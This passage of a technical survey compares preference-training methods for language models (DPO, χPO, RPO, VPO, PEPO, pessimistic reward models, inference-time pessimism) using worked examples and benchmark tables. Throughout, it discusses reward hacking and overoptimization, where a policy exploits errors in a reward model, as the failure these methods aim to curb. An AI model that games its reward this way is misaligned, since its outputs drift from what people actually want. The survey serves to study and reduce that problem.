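| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |

The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.30. DPO lowers it to 0.03, while χPO raises it to 0.36. A policy that always wrote a₀ would score 0.50.

DPO also makes both responses in the data less likely, including a₀, which labelers usually preferred to a₃. The probability of a₀ drops from 50% to 6% because DPO moves almost all the probability to a response that no one compared. This is one way DPO can lower the probability of chosen and rejected responses together. χPO raises the probability of a₀ here.

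Pessimism lowers the score when the guess happens to be right. If the estimate favors a₁, which is excellent, DPO scores 0.97 and χPO only 0.62. If a coin toss broke the tie, DPO would average 0.50 and χPO 0.49. So in this small example, χPO protects against the bad outcome but doesn't improve the average. Its advantage would be larger if many rare responses looked promising and few were good, because a guess would then usually be wrong.

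The difference between the methods grows with n, since the construction also makes the rare responses rarer. With 1,000 comparisons and β = 1/√1000, or about 0.03, the limit on the ratio keeps χPO's model from writing the bad response more than 2% of the time, while DPO's model writes it almost always. A larger β would protect DPO, but would also stop it from learning small differences that the data do support. Huang and colleagues extend the example with a second prompt that depends on such a difference. In the extended example, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n whatever β the developer chooses, with a probability that does not vanish as n grows. At that rate, halving the shortfall means going from 1,000 comparisons to a million. χPO's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

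This is consistent with the greedy offline guarantee, which holds without pessimism. That guarantee applies to the score with the KL penalty included, and its factor of e^(2/β + 1) grows exponentially in √n when β shrinks as 1/√n.

### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues compared χPO and DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries with about 93,000 training comparisons. They trained Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the trained model's summaries of 512 posts against the dataset's own. The table gives average win rates over three training runs, with standard errors.

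| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the error. A developer who tunes DPO carefully would gain little from switching, but a poor choice of β or too much training does less damage with χPO. With β = 0.005 and four epochs, DPO loses nearly every comparison, while χPO still wins about half. Longer training can still hurt χPO, whose win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs.

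The experiment tests the chi-squared penalty less directly than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues found that large probability ratios could make training unstable, so they replaced z with z^α and tried α = 1/4 and α = 1, along with two weights on the KL term. From their list of settings, it seems that only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used z + log z, and that the others, including every run at β = 0.005, used z^(1/4) plus a multiple of log z. The latter corresponds to a penalty between KL and chi-squared, with a weaker guarantee. With R = 1 and β = 0.005, it allows ratios of up to about 1.6 billion, compared with 201 for z + log z and about 7 × 10⁸⁶ for DPO. The results therefore support a penalty that grows faster than KL, but not chi-squared in particular. χPO also had an advantage over DPO because it had four settings to choose from at each β.

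*Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides independent evidence. It compared penalties in five environments where a policy can exploit a flawed reward, including RLHF and controlling a patient's glucose level. The chi-squared penalty often prevented reward hacking better than the KL penalty. The paper's explanation is also that the KL penalty grows linearly as the log-probability ratio rises, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to noisy labels and to labels altered to protect the labelers' privacy.

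Barla and colleagues ran a larger test on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from many language models, including GPT-4. χPO's theorem requires responses sampled from the reference policy, so it does not apply to this test. With other data, χPO may apply almost no penalty to a response unlike any that labelers compared.

Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO) can be used without knowing where the responses came from. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using low-rank adapters. To generate text, it first puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale. It then gives each response the lowest of these probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a response becomes likely only if every policy gives it a relatively high probability.

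The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting point on AlpacaEval 2, at each method's best epoch. The last column is DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning loss.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

χPO clearly beats DPO with a supervised loss on Mistral and ties with it on Llama, so it remains useful outside the conditions of its theorem. PEPO does better than both. But choosing the best epoch for each method hides the main advantage claimed for χPO, which is that it degrades less when training runs too long.

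PEPO's guarantee treats every response as separate and weakens as the number of possible responses grows, which makes it meaningless for text. Even for a problem with four responses and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 21 policies, but two or three worked best in practice. Adding more can hurt because each policy then has less data. The policies all start from the same pretrained model, so PEPO, like other ensembles, can miss errors that they share. It also does not produce a single set of weights for further training, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as a final step.

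### When no single score fits people's preferences

Single-policy guarantees depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has one score. A group's preferences can violate this assumption. If most people prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a, no set of scores reproduces their choices. A common goal in such cases is the minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

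Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of this winner is not enough to find it. They construct two problems with the same reference policy but different preferences. In each, the winner is at most twice as likely as the reference policy to produce any given response, so the data cover it well. Yet for any learning method and any number of comparisons, in at least one of the two problems some opponent beats the learned policy about 53% of the time or more, on average.

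More data of the same kind cannot help, because the two problems differ only in comparisons that the reference policy never produces. If responses have Bradley-Terry scores, comparing a response with one opponent whose score is known is enough to predict how it would do against any other such opponent. Without these scores, the data must include the opponents that might beat the response.

Huang and colleagues therefore give a weaker guarantee for this setting. They fit a model of the preferences, then repeatedly update a policy to do well against its current version, using the same combined penalty to keep it near the data. The method works if, for every policy, the data cover an opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as the best possible opponent. A dataset sampled from one reference policy may not meet that condition, and a developer cannot check whether it does without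 comparisons against those opponents.

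## How reversing one term turns optimism into pessimism

The loss that XPO, SELM and VPO use for exploration becomes a pessimistic loss for offline training when one term changes sign. Cen and colleagues write both versions of VPO as a single formula. They fit the reward r by minimizing

ℓ(r) − s · α · J*(r),

where ℓ(r) is the loss on the comparisons and J*(r) is the highest score that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Online, s = 1, and the formula favors reward functions under which some response is much better than the usual ones. Offline, s = −1, and it favors reward functions under which there is little to gain. Rewriting the formula as a loss on the policy gives

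- optimistic, for online training: DPO loss + αβ · E_cal[log π(y | x)]
- pessimistic, for offline training: DPO loss − αβ · E_cal[log π(y | x)].

The average is over responses from the calibration policy, which is often the reference policy. The optimistic loss lowers the probability of those responses, and the pessimistic loss raises it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also raises the probability of a given set of responses, so researchers call the pessimistic version "DPO+SFT".

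### What each sign does to a response that no one has compared

In the slow program example, suppose the reference policy writes Response A 50% of the time, Response B 49% and Response C, the unusual algorithm, 1%. Labelers have compared A and B often enough to settle their rewards at 2.0 and 2.3. Nobody has compared C, whose reward could be anywhere from −0.4 to 3.6. The table shows the policy that each loss favors when β = 0.25 and the added term is too weak to override the labels.

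| Term added to the DPO loss | Implied reward of C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, on reference responses | 3.6 | 74% |
| None | anything from −0.4 to 3.6 | 0% to 74% |
| Pessimistic, on reference responses | 2.2 | 1% |
| Pessimistic, on chosen responses | −0.4 | under 0.001% |

Without an added term, every value in the range fits the labels equally well, so the result depends on the details of training. Adding the optimistic term makes training favor the highest value.

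The effect of the pessimistic term depends on which responses the policy is trained to imitate. C makes up 1% of the reference policy's responses, so imitating them keeps C at 1%, which amounts to assuming that C is about as good as what the policy already writes. But C never appears among the chosen responses, so imitating those pushes its probability toward zero, as if C had the lowest possible reward. Adding a supervised term on chosen responses is therefore much more pessimistic than adding one on reference responses.

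### Deriving the supervised term from a worst case

Some preference training methods included a supervised term before this theory existed. DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO, includes one because DPO can make preferred answers less likely, and iterative reasoning preference optimization includes one to improve results on reasoning tasks. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives the term in four steps from a contest between a policy and an adversary that chooses the reward function.

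1. For each policy π, find the reward function r that minimizes η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + ℓ(r). The adversary can lower the policy's reward cheaply where there are few labels, but contradicting many labels makes ℓ(r) large. Subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy removes the arbitrary zero point.
2. Choose the policy whose worst case is best. This is a max-min problem, which is impractical to solve for a language model.
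3. Reverse the order: find the best policy for each reward function, then choose the reward function with the lowest total. The answer stays the same if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.
4. Use DPO's closed-form solution for the best policy. The total becomes the DPO loss minus ηβ · E_base[log π], up to a constant.

Liu and colleagues call the resulting method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They illustrate it with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a labeler preferred a to b. The DPO loss is minimized when b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c. In one solution, c has probability one half, even though it is the worst of the three. Adding log π(a) to the maximized objective leaves only the solution in which a has probability one. Changing β would not have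 the same effect. It changes how much weight each pair gets in DPO's gradient, but every pair still only raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

Cen and colleagues prove the same kind of worst-case guarantee for offline VPO. Its policy maximizes the lowest score over a set of reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The weight α determines the size of this set, so the developer doesn't have to compute an error range.

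Liu and colleagues prove that the max-min version's shortfall against any policy that the data cover well shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The proof allows general reward functions and requires the data to cover only that policy and the baseline. The guarantee extends to the practical loss only if the swap in step 3 is valid. Cen and colleagues' guarantee assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features, which makes the set convex. Their bound also depends on how well the data cover the learned policy, so it is not purely a single-policy guarantee.

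### Tests of the pessimistic loss

Liu and colleagues trained two open models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. They compared DPO with RPO, whose supervised term used the chosen responses. They used GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Measure | Mistral, RPO / DPO | Gemma, RPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate, 150 held-out prompts | 56.0 / 44.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
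| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 23.3 / 21.2 | 15.5 / 15.4 |
| MT-Bench, multi-turn questions graded 1 to 10 | 7.38 / 7.28 | 7.92 / 7.69 |

RPO leads on every measure, but with 150 prompts a win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither head-to-head result is clear evidence that RPO is better. The clearest effect was on the training data, where the log-probability of the chosen responses kept falling during DPO training but fell much less with RPO. This confirms that the supervised term works as designed, though raising the probability of the chosen responses doesn't by itself make new answers better.

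RPO raised the Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.1 points. SELM, whose added term has the opposite sign, gained the same amount over iterative DPO on a similar model. The two results are compatible because SELM collected new labels and RPO did not. But gains this small, from one or a few runs, cannot show that either term worked by changing how the model treats uncertain responses.

Cen and colleagues tested offline VPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired each correct answer with each of the three wrong ones and trained two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL. VPO was more accurate than DPO and IPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. This is good evidence that the term protects against the effects of training for too long, but little evidence about how it affects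 answers missing from the data, because every answer option appears in the comparisons.

They also ran two simulations with known rewards, one with 10 responses and one with 50. Averaged over 50 runs, offline VPO had a smaller shortfall than a learner that used the best-fitting reward without adjustment. The rewards were linear or unrestricted, so the convexity condition held.

### Why only the pessimistic version needs convexity

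Huang and colleagues prove that DPO+SFT can lose its single-policy guarantee when the set of reward functions is not convex. The reward functions a neural network can represent generally do not form a convex set, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their outputs.

The counterexample uses the four-response problem described earlier, in which a₀ is decent and common, a₁ is excellent and rare, and a₂ is bad and rare. The learner considers only the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂. If neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data, both functions fit the labels equally well.

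The supervised term cannot break this tie. The two reward functions lead to policies that differ only in that the probabilities of a₁ and a₂ are swapped. The reference policy generates these two responses equally often, so the term has the same value for both policies. Imitating the chosen responses would not help either, because both policies give the more common responses, a₀ and a₃, the same probabilities. If the tie is broken in favor of the wrong reward function, DPO+SFT returns the same policy as DPO, whatever the weight on the supervised term. In the earlier case with ten comparisons and β = 0.1, that policy's average true reward was 0.03.

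The original max-min problem has a much better solution, a policy that produces a₀ 83% of the time and a₁ and a₂ about 8% each, for an average reward of 0.50. This policy is optimal for the average of the two reward functions, under which both rare responses are only as good as a₀. DPO+SFT can't return this policy because that average is not among the candidates. If a developer added the average as a third candidate, DPO+SFT would choose it, since it fits the labels equally well and has a lower J*.

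Raising β does not solve the problem for DPO+SFT once the second prompt is added, just as it doesn't for DPO. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 6%, the shortfall is at least 1/16 when β is below 1/(2 log n) and at least 0.043/log n when β is above that threshold.

The optimistic loss avoids this difficulty because it chooses both the reward function and the policy to maximize the score, after accounting for the fit to the labels. The order of two maximizations never affects the result, so step 3 needs no condition. Xie and colleagues could therefore prove their guarantee for XPO without convexity. Online training also corrects a wrong guess between a₁ and a₂, because the policy generates the overrated response and a labeler compares it with another.

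The pessimistic loss, however, is easier to minimize by gradient descent. If the rewards can vary freely or are linear in fixed features, the DPO loss and J* are both convex functions of the reward. Their sum, the pessimistic loss, is therefore convex too and has no local minimum worse than the global one. The optimistic loss subtracts J* instead, which can create such a minimum. In the slow program example, the optimistic term pushes C's probability further in whichever direction it has already moved from 1%. If early training slightly lowers that probability, gradient descent can take C's implied reward to −0.4 instead of 3.6.

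The counterexample proves that the supervised term does not provide protection in every case, but it does not show that DPO+SFT fails on real language models. It depends on an exact tie and a set of only two reward functions, whereas a large model can probably represent something close to their average. The guaranteed loss is also small when β is large (0.006 on a reward scale of 0 to 1 with 1,000 comparisons). The tests by Barla and colleagues are more relevant to practice. In those tests, χPO clearly beat DPO with a supervised loss on only one of two models.

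### From offline data to exploration

A developer could use the pessimistic loss on existing comparisons and then switch to the optimistic one when new labels become available. Liu and colleagues propose combining RPO with exploration in this way but leave it to future work.

The first stage can make the second much harder. In the slow program example, imitating the chosen responses leaves C with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Suppose the developer then makes this model the new reference policy, as SELM does after each iteration, and C's true reward is 3.6. Even the best policy under the new KL penalty would write C only 0.007% of the time, compared with 74% under the original reference policy. Labels showing that C is excellent would hardly change this. If the first stage imitates reference responses instead, C's probability stays at 1%, and the best policy under the new reference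 writes it 69% of the time. Keeping the original reference policy for the KL penalty would avoid the problem in both cases.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) studied offline and online training together before these losses existed. Its offline method subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward, and its online method starts with an offline warm-up, then collects new labels in rounds. The analysis assumes linear rewards. Bose, Xiong and colleagues object in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) that its treatment of combined training requires data that cover the best policy and does not measure how many comparisons the combination saves.

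Hybrid Preference Optimization (HPO) has no pessimistic stage. In each round, it labels one new pair of responses and draws γ pairs from the old dataset. It then minimizes the sum of XPO's optimistic term and the DPO loss on both kinds of data. With γ = 0, HPO is the same as XPO. A larger γ makes more use of the old comparisons, but too large a value can hinder exploration.

The old data reduce how much the learner has to explore. When rewards are linear in d features, Bose and colleagues prove that HPO's shortfall after T new comparisons is at most about √(d · d_hyb / T), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the reward range. Here d_hyb is the number of directions in feature space that the old data barely cover. Online learning from scratch has a worst-case shortfall of at least about √(d² / T). If the old data cover 90 of 100 directions well, then under these bounds HPO needs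 about a tenth as many new comparisons to reach the same shortfall. The old responses don't have to be good, because comparisons between mediocre responses still show which features people value.

Bose and colleagues also claim an advantage over purely offline learning, but this claim is less convincing because it compares HPO's result on a helpful dataset with the offline result on the worst one. HPO's bound also still depends exponentially on the reward range, as XPO's does.

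HPO was tested only in a simulation with 500 possible responses and 100 features. HPO started with 500 comparisons sampled from the reference policy, too few for offline DPO or offline VPO to find a good policy. With the same total number of comparisons, HPO came closer to the best policy than online DPO, online VPO and the offline methods. This supports reusing old comparisons during exploration, but it doesn't test whether a pessimistic first stage would help.

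*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also starts from old comparisons, but explores through random sampling instead of an optimistic term. Its algorithm, warmPref-PS, uses posterior sampling. It repeatedly draws a reward function at random, favoring functions that are more plausible given the data, and chooses the best response under that function. It tries uncertain responses because some of the draws rate them highly. One intended use is personalization, where a model trained on many people's preferences adapts quickly to one user. The method can use comparisons from an unreliable labeler, but its new feedback consists of numerical ratings. A rating gives direct information about the size of a reward, which makes it easier to separate a good response from an excellent one than it is with comparisons.

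## Pessimism in reward scores and at sampling time

χPO and DPO+SFT build pessimism into the policy's loss. A developer who keeps a separate reward model can instead lower the scores of responses whose reward is uncertain and then optimize as usual. This can happen during training or only when the finished model answers a prompt.

### A lower bound for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards of the form θᵀz, where z is a fixed embedding. Their pessimistic maximum likelihood method first fits θ to the labels in the ordinary way, then builds the confidence ellipsoid of weights that remain plausible. It scores each policy by its average reward under the worst weights in the ellipsoid:

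Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀ(z_π − v) − b · √((z_π − v)ᵀH⁻¹(z_π − v)).

Here z_π is the average embedding of the policy's responses, v is a fixed reference vector, H is the ellipsoid's matrix, and b is its width. The method returns the policy with the highest Ĵ.

The reference vector matters because comparisons only give information about differences between responses. Suppose two responses have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), and labelers have compared them 100 times. The embeddings differ only in the second feature. With λ = 0.01 and v = 0, the square root for the first response is 10, because the comparisons give no information about the first feature. With v = (1, 0), it is 0.1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common embedding in the data as v.

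If the data cover the best policy's average embedding, the method's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues show that this guarantee fails without pessimism by constructing a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

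The method does not transfer directly to a neural network, whose embedding changes during training. Zhu and colleagues present InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the original policy as a practical substitute, but χPO's analysis shows that this substitute can be very weak. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies the lower bound to best-of-N sampling. Its bound is exact only as the number of comparisons approaches infinity, whereas Zhu and colleagues' bound holds for any number.

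### Conservative scores from an ensemble

A developer with an ensemble of reward models can use the lowest member's score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both against the plain mean. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels for 46,000 prompts, and in one version the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in random seed, and used them to optimize a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

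In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, but the two conservative rules did not. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered performance considerably.

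Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. Taking the mean of the models' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, or nearly as well, and taking the minimum did worse overall. In best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries, the average single model produced a win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretrained model and to 90% when they did not, so diversity among the models helped more than a conservative rule. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, ensembles hardly helped, because every model gave higher scores to short summaries that left out numbers.

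The difference from the 2023 results may come partly from the labels. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and to evaluate the outcome, and the errors they added to the labels were random. Human labels also contain systematic preferences, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, which every ensemble member can learn and exaggerate.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. An adversary may replace the believed distribution p of a response's reward with any other distribution, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case for the developer is a score of

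−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

A large β penalizes the adversary's changes heavily, so the score is close to the mean, while a β near zero gives a score close to the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Reversing both minus signs in the formula gives an optimistic score, which for a normal distribution is the mean plus the variance divided by 2β.

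Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Exact worst-case score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 |

At β = 0.25, subtracting the variance gives a score lower than any ensemble member's. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, with a typical relative error of 71% for five. Hahami and colleagues recommend λ = 1/(2β) as a default, with β taken from the policy's KL penalty, but they do not test it. Coste and colleagues' best setting in best-of-N sampling was λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1. At the KL weight of 0.01 that worked with PPO, the default would be λ = 50, which is a very strong penalty given how noisy the variance estimate is.

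None of these rules can correct an overestimate that every ensemble member shares, because even the lowest score is then too high. Partly shared errors also weaken the variance penalty by reducing disagreement among members.

### Training the reward model against its own favorites

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) does not need an estimate of uncertainty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and continue training it to minimize

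ℓ(r) + η · (E_best-of-n[r] − E_ref[r]),

where ℓ(r) is the loss on the comparisons. At each step, the system draws n responses to a prompt and finds the one the reward model scores highest. It then lowers that score relative to the score of a reference response. This is the contest between a policy and an adversary behind RPO, but without the KL penalty. Restricting the policy to best-of-n sampling makes the contest easy to solve, since picking the highest-scoring sample is already the best such a policy can do under the current reward model.

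Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and used a 32-billion-parameter model to compare their outputs with human summaries. In best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The table shows the win rates after PPO, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
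| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse that the ordinary one caused. Adding the penalty then lowered the win rate, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that KL regularization rules out good policies unnecessarily. But PET's best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so on this task PET replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, PET scored 98.3% and the best baseline, DPO, scored 95.0%.

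The theory does not explain why PET works so far from the reference policy. The guarantee applies only to best-of-n policies that the data cover well, and best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence from that reference policy of about 3.2, compared with 114 for the PPO policy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models on a few tasks.

PET can lower an overestimate that a whole ensemble would share, as long as the labels do not support that overestimate. If labelers prefer the flawed answers, PET cannot correct the scores, because doing so would raise the loss on the comparisons. PET also lowers the scores of excellent answers that nobody has compared, because it cannot distinguish them from overrated ones.

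A related approach trains the reward model on inputs designed to fool it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with such reward models stayed closer to the reference policy, and an AI judge preferred their answers. The most heavily trained reward model predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one but still produced better policies. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons therefore only partly indicates how easily a policy can exploit a reward model.

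### Why best-of-N sampling gets worse

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged and uses the reward model only to choose among the policy's responses. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the reward model overrates.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the shortfall against any policy with coverage coefficient C. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses and R the reward range. Once N is larger than about C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

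R · C · log(R/ε) / N + ε√N.

The first term accounts for the loss from drawing too few samples. The second comes from the rule that links reward error to coverage. Best-of-N sampling can only select one of its N draws, so it makes no response more than N times as likely as the reference policy does. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and its average reward error is at most ε√N.

With the best N, the guaranteed upper bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best bound any method can guarantee is proportional to ε. If the reward range and coverage are both 1 and ε is 0.01, these bounds are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring logarithms and constants. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling cannot achieve a better rate in general, although it can if no response is much more likely under the target policy than under the reference policy.

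How quickly the harm grows with the number of samples, N, depends on the kind of error. For an ensemble whose average has normally distributed errors with variance v, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overestimate of the selected response is at most √(2v · log N), apart from a constant offset for each prompt. Going from 4 samples to 64 multiplies that bound by 1.7 but multiplies ε√N by 4. The ε√N rate allows for rare responses that the reward model badly overrates.

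*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which quality must eventually fall as sampling increases, and proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the best amount of sampling. Finding this amount requires some measure of true quality, and the best amount can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Chi-squared regularization without training

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of the regularization. It aims to sample from

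π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ) / β),

where r̂ is the estimated reward and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty with weight β. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Draw N responses, score them, and find the λ for which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average 1.
2. Go through a second set of N responses, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − λ)/β.
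3. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy produces an ordinary answer 79% of the time, a good one 20% of the time and a defective one 1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores ordinary answers at 0.4 and good ones at 0.8, but it scores defective ones at 1 when their true reward is 0. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.386, and the algorithm accepts 2% of ordinary answers, 67% of good ones and every defective one. The table assumes that step 1 finds λ exactly.

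| Method | Ordinary | Good | Defective | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Best of 4 | 39% | 57% | 4% | 0.61 |
| Best of 64 | under 0.1% | 53% | 47% | 0.42 |
| Pessimistic, N = 4 | 44% | 52% | 4% | 0.59 |
| Pessimistic, N = 64 | 11% | 83% | 6% | 0.71 |

With four samples, the pessimistic algorithm rejects all of them about half the time, so it does slightly worse than best-of-4. With 64 samples, best-of-N returns a defective answer whenever there is one among them, and its average falls below the reference policy's. The pessimistic algorithm returns a defective answer 6% of the time, and more samples would not raise that share. Best-of-11 would reach 0.69, so most of the pessimistic algorithm's advantage here comes from not having to know the right N.

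The results reverse if the rare answer's score is correct and its true reward is 1. Best-of-64 then averages 0.89 and the pessimistic algorithm 0.77. Pessimism also fails when the scoring error affects frequent answers. If the frequent answers scored 0.8 are padded and worth 0.2, and the rare one is still worthless, the pessimistic algorithm writes padded answers 83% of the time and averages a reward of 0.21, compared with 0.36 for the reference policy. The penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the reference, so it gives little protection against scoring errors on answers that the reference policy already writes often.

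Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm's shortfall is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

provided N is at least about R/β, ignoring logarithms. With β = ε/√C, this matches the best possible rate. For a fixed β, the bound holds however large N becomes, although performance can still decline toward the bound if it starts out better. Under a KL penalty, the same sampling procedure would need on the order of e^(R/β) draws. The guarantee is loose, however. In the example, its three terms add up to 0.82 against a policy that always writes good answers, while the actual shortfall is 0.09.

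Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions with a budget of 8,192 samples. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, for the weakest and strongest reward models on grade-school math and for one other case.

| Task and reward model | Pessimistic | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 |
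| GSM8K, ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| MATH, GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 |

Pessimism had a higher average than best-of-N in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each combination but did not tune N for best-of-N. Pessimism helped most clearly with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N gave worse answers than the base model. They suspect that these tasks understate the advantage of pessimism, because in their theory best-of-N does nearly as well when answers are either right or wrong.

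### Penalizing unfamiliar responses one at a time

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that chi-squared regularization is too conservative because it penalizes departures from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. The paper's method, caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. Exploration methods in other areas of reinforcement learning add the same kind of error to the reward as a bonus.

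They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems and tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

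The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large N on GSM8K. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best, which suggests the reward model was making selection worse there. Familiarity is a useful guide when typical answers are often right, but it would penalize a correct solution that uses an unusual method.

Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. They attribute the large penalty to the answer's lack of the required format, which is easier to detect than faulty reasoning. A predictor that matched the reward model's features more closely selected slightly worse answers, because it also predicted unusual responses well.

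## How the comparisons sent to labelers are chosen

Pessimism limits the harm from a wrong reward estimate, but correcting the estimate requires new labels. A developer usually has far more prompts than labels, and the model can write many responses to each prompt. In each round of training, the system samples several responses per prompt and uses an acquisition rule to choose which pairs to send to labelers, until the label budget runs out. Some rules are designed to learn the reward of every response, and others to find the best response or the most useful training pair.

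### Uncertain labels and disagreeing models

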